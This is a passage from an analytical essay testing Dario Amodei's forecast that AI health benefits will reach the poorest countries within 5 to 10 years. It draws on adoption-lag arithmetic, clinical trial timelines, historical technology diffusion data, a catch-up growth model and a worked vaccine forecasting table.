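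One of their predictions already looks doubtful. They expected that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interest. In the 2026 study of professional canvassers, AI was better at getting people to give real money to charity, which is at least close to acting against their own interest.

For health care in poor countries, the dispute matters less than it seems. A model that improved itself overnight would not have put a camera in an eye clinic or paid for a second dose of HPV vaccine. The barriers are price and delivery, which software doesn't remove. The critics' view would matter a great deal if very advanced AI could also run factories and build equipment cheaply.

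### Is half in ten years plausible?

Simple arithmetic can test Amodei's 50%. Suppose AI produces health solutions at an even rate for T years, and the poorest countries start using each one L years after it is ready. At the end of year T, the solutions from the last L years are still waiting, so

share in use = (T − L) / T

The share is one half when the average lag L is half of T, so Amodei's 5 to 10 years imply an average lag of 2.5 to 5 years. The table shows other lags, and its last column is for solutions that only ever reach 80% of the people who need them.

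| Lag in years | Share in use after 5 years | Share in use after 10 years | After 10 years, with 80% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 90% | 72% |
| 2.5 | 50% | 75% | 60% |
| 5 | 0% | 50% | 40% |
| 8 | 0% | 20% | 16% |
| 12 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Few of the cases were that quick. The later pneumococcal vaccines took about eight years from first licence to reach half of the children in Gavi-supported countries who complete their basic shots, and Hib vaccine took about 22. Egypt eventually treated four million hepatitis C patients, more than half of them within five years of the first approval, which just matches the slower end of Amodei's range. But Egypt is a middle-income country that made the disease a national priority, and his forecast is about the poorest countries on average. Lenacapavir reached its first African countries in five months, but most of the people donors hope to reach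 have not yet received it.

The formula underestimates early benefits because it treats each solution as unused until year L and fully used afterwards, while real use grows gradually. If coverage rose steadily from no one in year 2 to everyone in year 14, half of the people would have the solution after eight years, as with the pneumococcal vaccines. About 27% of the possible benefit would then arrive by year 10, compared with 20% under the formula, and about 8% by year 5, compared with none.

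Solutions also differ in value. If a single-dose malaria vaccine saved more lives than the next twenty inventions together and reached villages first, half of the benefit could arrive long before half of the solutions did. Amodei points to solutions of this kind, such as single-dose vaccines, gene drives, and the top-down campaigns that have eradicated or nearly eradicated some diseases. Smallpox is his leading example. The first smallpox vaccine dates from 1796 and the disease disappeared in the 1970s, though for most of that time nobody was trying to eradicate it worldwide.

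He also expects refusal to fade, because he thinks anti-technology movements are usually more vocal than effective. The vaccine record mostly supports him, since refusal leaves far fewer children unvaccinated than poor access does. Poor access is the bigger problem for his figure.

Amodei's sentence could also mean that each benefit takes 5 to 10 years to reach the poorest countries, which would be an ordinary lag for a well-funded vaccine. He probably did not mean this, since he introduces his guesses as covering the 5 to 10 years after powerful AI arrives. If he meant that period, it is optimistic but possible that half the benefits would reach the poorest countries within ten years, provided the most valuable solutions are easy to deliver and someone has promised to buy them. For half to reach them within five years, those countries would have to do better than Egypt did.

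### Trials come first

The formula starts when a solution is ready for use, which for a new drug means after it has passed its trials. Amodei allows about a year per drug. He argues that trials are slow mostly because researchers have to measure the effects of drugs that barely work, and that a drug with a large effect needs a smaller study and gets faster approval. Regulators approved the COVID-19 mRNA vaccines in nine months, and he thinks two months would have been enough.

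In *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, Ruxandra Teslo (2026), who co-founded a project to make trials easier to run, responds to a later interview in which Amodei again suggested one year. Teslo says he confuses a trial's chance of success with its speed. About 90% of the drugs that enter trials fail, and AI could improve that. But a better drug doesn't speed up patient recruitment, the shipping of vials to hospitals or the progression of a slow disease.

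Her example is osteoporosis, which weakens the bones, mostly in women after menopause. Tests of osteoporosis drugs on rats predict human results unusually well, so 83.7% of final-stage trials succeed, compared with about 58% across all diseases. AI is supposed to create roughly these conditions for other diseases. Yet only two osteoporosis drugs are in late-stage development. To show that a drug prevents fractures, a company has to follow 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years, which costs $500 million to $1 billion.

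Amodei is partly right about the size of the effect. Under the sample-size rule applied earlier to the Penda trial, a drug that prevented every fracture would need roughly a quarter as many people as one that prevented half of them. Researchers can also stop a trial early when the benefit is overwhelming. But they would still have to wait for fractures to occur in the comparison group and for side effects that take years to appear. For drugs meant to slow aging, the most important outcome would take decades to observe.

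Slow trials also affect which drugs companies develop. Teslo cites a 2015 study that found blood cancers attracted 112% more private research money than solid tumors. For blood cancers, American regulators usually accept an early marker of success, such as a laboratory measurement, instead of waiting to see who survives. If AI makes drug design cheap while trials stay slow, companies will probably develop many drugs for diseases whose trials can use early markers and few for the others.

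Regulators could shorten some of the wait by accepting more early markers. But it took 12 years to get bone density accepted as a marker for osteoporosis, mostly because companies didn't pool their data and nobody had a reason to pay for the work. In Australia, most early trials can start once an ethics committee approves them, and people in the industry told Teslo that sites there can begin giving patients a drug about twice as fast as in the United States. Drug company executives and doctors raise the same doubts about trials and approvals in Shrivastav's *AI To End Cancer, Alzheimer's & Heart Disease?* (2026).

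If a trial takes C years, the share in use becomes (T − C − L) / T, counting from discovery. With Amodei's one year for trials, half of the solutions would be in use after 5 to 10 years only if the lag after the trials were 1.5 to 4 years. With four years, the middle of the range for an osteoporosis trial, the lag would have to be one year for half to be in use by year 10. Reaching half by year 5 would be impossible, because the trials would take four of the five years.

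Some AI discoveries should reach people much faster than this. On the podcast Hard Drugs, Dattani and Trefethen discuss finding new uses for existing drugs, which AI might do by spotting patterns in medical records. Trefethen is hopeful about this approach because manufacturers already know how to make simple pills very cheaply, while gene therapies and antibodies are harder to get to everyone who needs them. Researchers would still have to test each drug for its new use, but they would already know a good deal about its side effects.

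### Arriving sooner, used less

The longest record of lags comes from *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017), which covers 25 technologies in 139 countries over two centuries. Comin and Mestieri plotted the use of each technology over time and found that the curves for different countries have much the same shape. A curve further to the right means the technology arrived later, and a lower curve means people use it less. This let them estimate the adoption lag and the intensity of use separately.

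Countries adopted technologies an average of 42 years after their invention. This lag fell from 130 years for mechanical spindles, invented in 1779, to 14 for mobile phones and 6 for the internet, and it fell fastest in the countries that had been slowest to adopt. On average, non-Western countries used a technology 47% as intensively as Western ones, and this gap, unlike the lag, was larger for newer technologies. For the typical country in the data, the figure was about 83% for spindles and 47% for the internet. A later study by Fink and colleagues, which covered more technologies, found a similar lag and a similar gap.

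This second trend was the main reason the income gap between countries widened in the twentieth century. Western countries were 1.9 times as rich as the others in 1820 and 7.2 times as rich in 2000. In Comin and Mestieri's model, differences in how technology spread account for about three-quarters of the increase.

The data are an imperfect guide to AI in medicine. Comin and Mestieri chose major technologies with data from both rich and poor countries, so inventions that never caught on are missing. The true average lag for a promising new tool is therefore probably longer. Only 65% of the country-technology pairs gave plausible and precise estimates. The three medical technologies (heart surgery, kidney transplants and liver transplants) need hospitals and surgeons, unlike a pill. Their average lags were 13 to 19 years, but each had usable estimates for only 16 to 24 countries.

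The record supports Amodei more on how quickly solutions reach poor countries than on how much people there use them. If lags keep shrinking, new AI tools could reach most countries within a year or so, as ChatGPT did. Suppose the lag were one year and people in poor countries then used each solution 47% as much as people in rich ones. After ten years, they would have about 42% of the benefit that rich countries had reached (0.47 × 9/10). That is not far below Amodei's 50%, but their share could never rise above 47% unless they used the solutions more. A forecaster who assumed only a delay would expect them to catch up.

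### Ten years behind

Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026), by its grantmaker Rafael Latham-Proença, presents a model that applies lags to income instead of medicines. The mathematics is in a separate note, *Catch-up growth after AI* (Latham-Proença, 2026).

The model treats an economy as a long list of tasks, each done by a person or a machine. A firm hands a task to a machine once the machine becomes cheaper. AI makes machines steadily cheaper, so more tasks switch each year and growth speeds up. Poor countries go through the same change later because lower wages leave less to save, and because high interest rates and unreliable power make machines more expensive to finance and run. In the post's example, a robot that costs $50,000 a year saves money if it replaces a $65,000 worker in Seattle but loses money if it replaces a $2,000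 worker in Lilongwe, Malawi.

The length of the delay, D, depends on how many times machine costs have to halve before the poor country breaks even:

D = years for machine costs to halve × log₂(cost disadvantage)

If a country's ratio of machine costs to labor costs is ten times that of the leading economies, machine costs must halve about 3.3 times to make up the difference (2^3.3 ≈ 10). If they halve every three years, that takes about ten years. The raw wage gap between Seattle and Lilongwe is more than thirtyfold, which would imply about 15 years. But workers with lower wages often produce less per hour, so the true disadvantage is smaller than the wage gap.

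The formula is more useful for explaining the delay than for estimating its length, because Latham-Proença has no direct estimate of either the tenfold disadvantage or the three-year halving. His ten-year estimate comes mainly from Comin and Mestieri's figures. In those figures, slow countries got the internet, computers and mobile phones six to eight years after fast ones, and he adds a few years because slow countries also use them less intensively. He then shows that plausible numbers in the formula also give ten years, but this adds little evidence.

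A fixed delay causes a large income gap when growth is fast. In the central scenario, growth in the leading economies rises from 2% to 18% a year over 15 years, and poor countries get the same boost ten years late. After 25 years, their average income is about a fifth of what it would have been without the delay, because they miss ten years of an extra 16 percentage points of growth, and e^(0.16 × 10) is about 5.

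Latham-Proença estimates the welfare loss as equivalent to 1.86 billion lives, and the gain from each year of faster adoption as equivalent to 115 million. These figures convert lost income into lives and are not forecasts of deaths. In the funder's own units, a 1% rise in one person's income for one year is worth $500 and a life is worth $3.3 million, so 6,600 such raises count as one life. The total is so large because the calculation covers 5.4 billion people and a fivefold difference in income.

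The result depends heavily on how much work machines take over. The 18% comes from another economic model of an economy with no tasks left for humans, and reaching it requires robots that can cook, build and farm almost as well as people. Latham-Proença says he chose this assumption on purpose, to show what follows if the optimists about AI are right, and concedes that the point matters much less if AI can't automate physical work.

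| Share of remaining human work that machines take over | Growth at the end of the transition | Income without the delay, compared with income after a ten-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 18% a year | 5.0 times as high |
| 75% | 12.1% a year | about 2.7 times |
| 50% | 7.7% a year | about 1.8 times |
| Far less, with AI adding 1 point to growth | 3% a year | about 1.1 times |

The bottom rows are closer to what most forecasters expect. In one survey's scenario of rapid AI progress, AI experts forecast growth of about 5% a year in 2050, and economists forecast less. The International Monetary Fund estimates that wide use of AI would raise sub-Saharan Africa's output by about 4% in total over ten years. A fivefold gap is therefore possible and worth planning for, but it is not the expected result.

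A more basic objection is that poor countries may never adopt as much as rich ones. The model assumes that Mali eventually automates as much as the United States, only later. But Britain went from about five times as rich as Mali in 1800 to about 25 times as rich today, two centuries after the Industrial Revolution began. ORS coverage in Africa is also still far below 100%, decades after the salts arrived.

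Latham-Proença recognizes that no value of D can reproduce a permanent shortfall in use. With a pure delay, the gap stops growing at about fivefold. If poor countries instead stopped at half automation while still being compared with the full boost, they would fall behind by a further 10 percentage points a year, and the gap would double about every seven years for as long as the fast growth lasted.

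Adoption could also go faster than in the past. If machine costs fall quickly enough to transform rich countries in five years, they fall quickly for everyone else too, so a very fast takeoff makes a very long delay elsewhere less likely. Huge profits would give investors a reason to build the missing power lines. Latham-Proença expects this to help less where countries lack skills, foreign currency or the machines themselves, because manufacturers would sell first to customers in high-wage countries.

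### What a year's delay costs

If AI will cure diseases, slowing it down seems to mean more deaths, as supporters of faster AI often argue. Long adoption lags appear to answer this argument, because delaying a cure by a year seems to do no harm if it would then go unused for eight years.

That answer is wrong if the lag is fixed. If poor countries adopt every cure eight years after its discovery, delaying a discovery from 2030 to 2031 delays their access from 2038 to 2039. If the cure would save 100,000 lives a year there, 100,000 more people die because of the delay, and the length of the lag affects only when those deaths occur.

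Low coverage does reduce the number of lives lost by delaying a cure. Suppose a disease kills a million people a year. At the invented rates from the first section, which multiply to 37.8%, a year of the cure would save 378,000 of them, not the million an advocate might claim. Other progress can reduce that number further. Deaths from diarrhea in young children, for example, have fallen so far since 2000 that a cure today would prevent many fewer than it would have then.

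The answer changes if delivery capacity is the limit. Suppose a health ministry has the staff and money to introduce one new tool a year, and several proven tools are already waiting, each of which would save 10,000 lives a year. AI then adds another tool of the same value. If that tool arrives a year late, the ministry introduces one of the others in the meantime, and the delay does no harm as long as the queue lasts.

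If the AI tool is better than the ones in the queue, a year's delay loses some lives, but fewer than the tool would save in a year. Suppose the AI tool would save 30,000 lives a year and an ordinary tool 10,000. If the AI tool arrives on time, the ministry adopts it this year and the ordinary tool next year. If it arrives a year late, the ministry adopts them in the reverse order. Both are in use by the second year either way, so the delay loses 20,000 lives rather than 30,000.

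Some products have waited in queues like this, such as the vaccines that countries were slow to introduce after Gavi had agreed to pay, and the hepatitis C pills that millions of diagnosed patients still lack. But lenacapavir had clinics and money ready, so it didn't have to wait behind other products. AI could also speed up the queue, for example by helping clinics plan deliveries, and a delay to AI would then postpone that help too.

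So the loss from delay depends on the place and the product. The fixed-lag calculation is roughly right in rich countries, where doctors can prescribe a new pill within weeks, and for products that need little from a health system, such as a forecast sent by text message. In the poorest health systems, the queue is often a better description, and delaying a new treatment by a year probably loses considerably less than a year of its benefits.

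If a country adopts a cure after a fixed lag, shortening that lag by a year is worth as much to the country as inventing the cure a year earlier. Anyone who thinks delaying AI by a year would be a disaster for the poor should therefore care almost as much about Gavi's budget. These calculations count only AI's benefits. If a delay also made a catastrophe less likely, forecasts would have to weigh that against the benefits lost, and even Latham-Proença ranks preventing AI catastrophes above faster catch-up.

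### Making the forecast

A forecaster can start by identifying the main constraint, for example by asking what would still stop people from benefiting if the AI worked perfectly tomorrow. Amodei proposes a similar test for science, with the example of an air force that has run out of planes and so gains nothing from more pilots. AI eye exams in American clinics are limited by cameras and staff time, so a forecast for the exams should be based on how fast clinics acquire those. A more accurate program should hardly change the forecast.

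The forecaster should next find past cases with the same constraint, including some in which adoption was fast. The forecaster should choose them by features known in advance, such as who pays, what the user has to do and whether the clinics exist, because choosing them by outcome would predetermine the forecast. For an AI-designed vaccine, the comparison group would include the Hib vaccine, which took decades to spread, and the group A meningitis vaccine, whose campaigns began seven months after it was first licensed.

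The last step is to give ranges for adoption as well as for the technology. The table gives both for a hypothetical vaccine against a disease that kills 500,000 people a year. The number of deaths prevented in the first ten years is 500,000 × coverage × efficacy × the years of use left after approval and the lag.

| Forecast | Years to approval | Efficacy | Lag after approval | Coverage | Deaths prevented in ten years |
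|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores adoption | 4 | 75% | none | 100% | 2.25 million |
| Middle | 4 | 75% | 4 years | 70% | 525,000 |
| Fast adoption | 4 | 75% | 1 year | 85% | 1.6 million |
| Slow adoption | 4 | 75% | 8 years | 50% | 0 |
| Better technology | 2 | 90% | 4 years | 70% | 1.3 million |
| Worse technology | 6 | 60% | 4 years | 70% | 0 |

The middle forecast is less than a quarter of the one that ignores adoption. With these numbers, uncertainty about adoption changes the result at least as much as uncertainty about the vaccine does. The ten-year cutoff also matters because, with slow adoption, people start getting the vaccine in year 12, and from then on it saves about 190,000 lives a year. A forecaster should therefore give the starting date along with the total.
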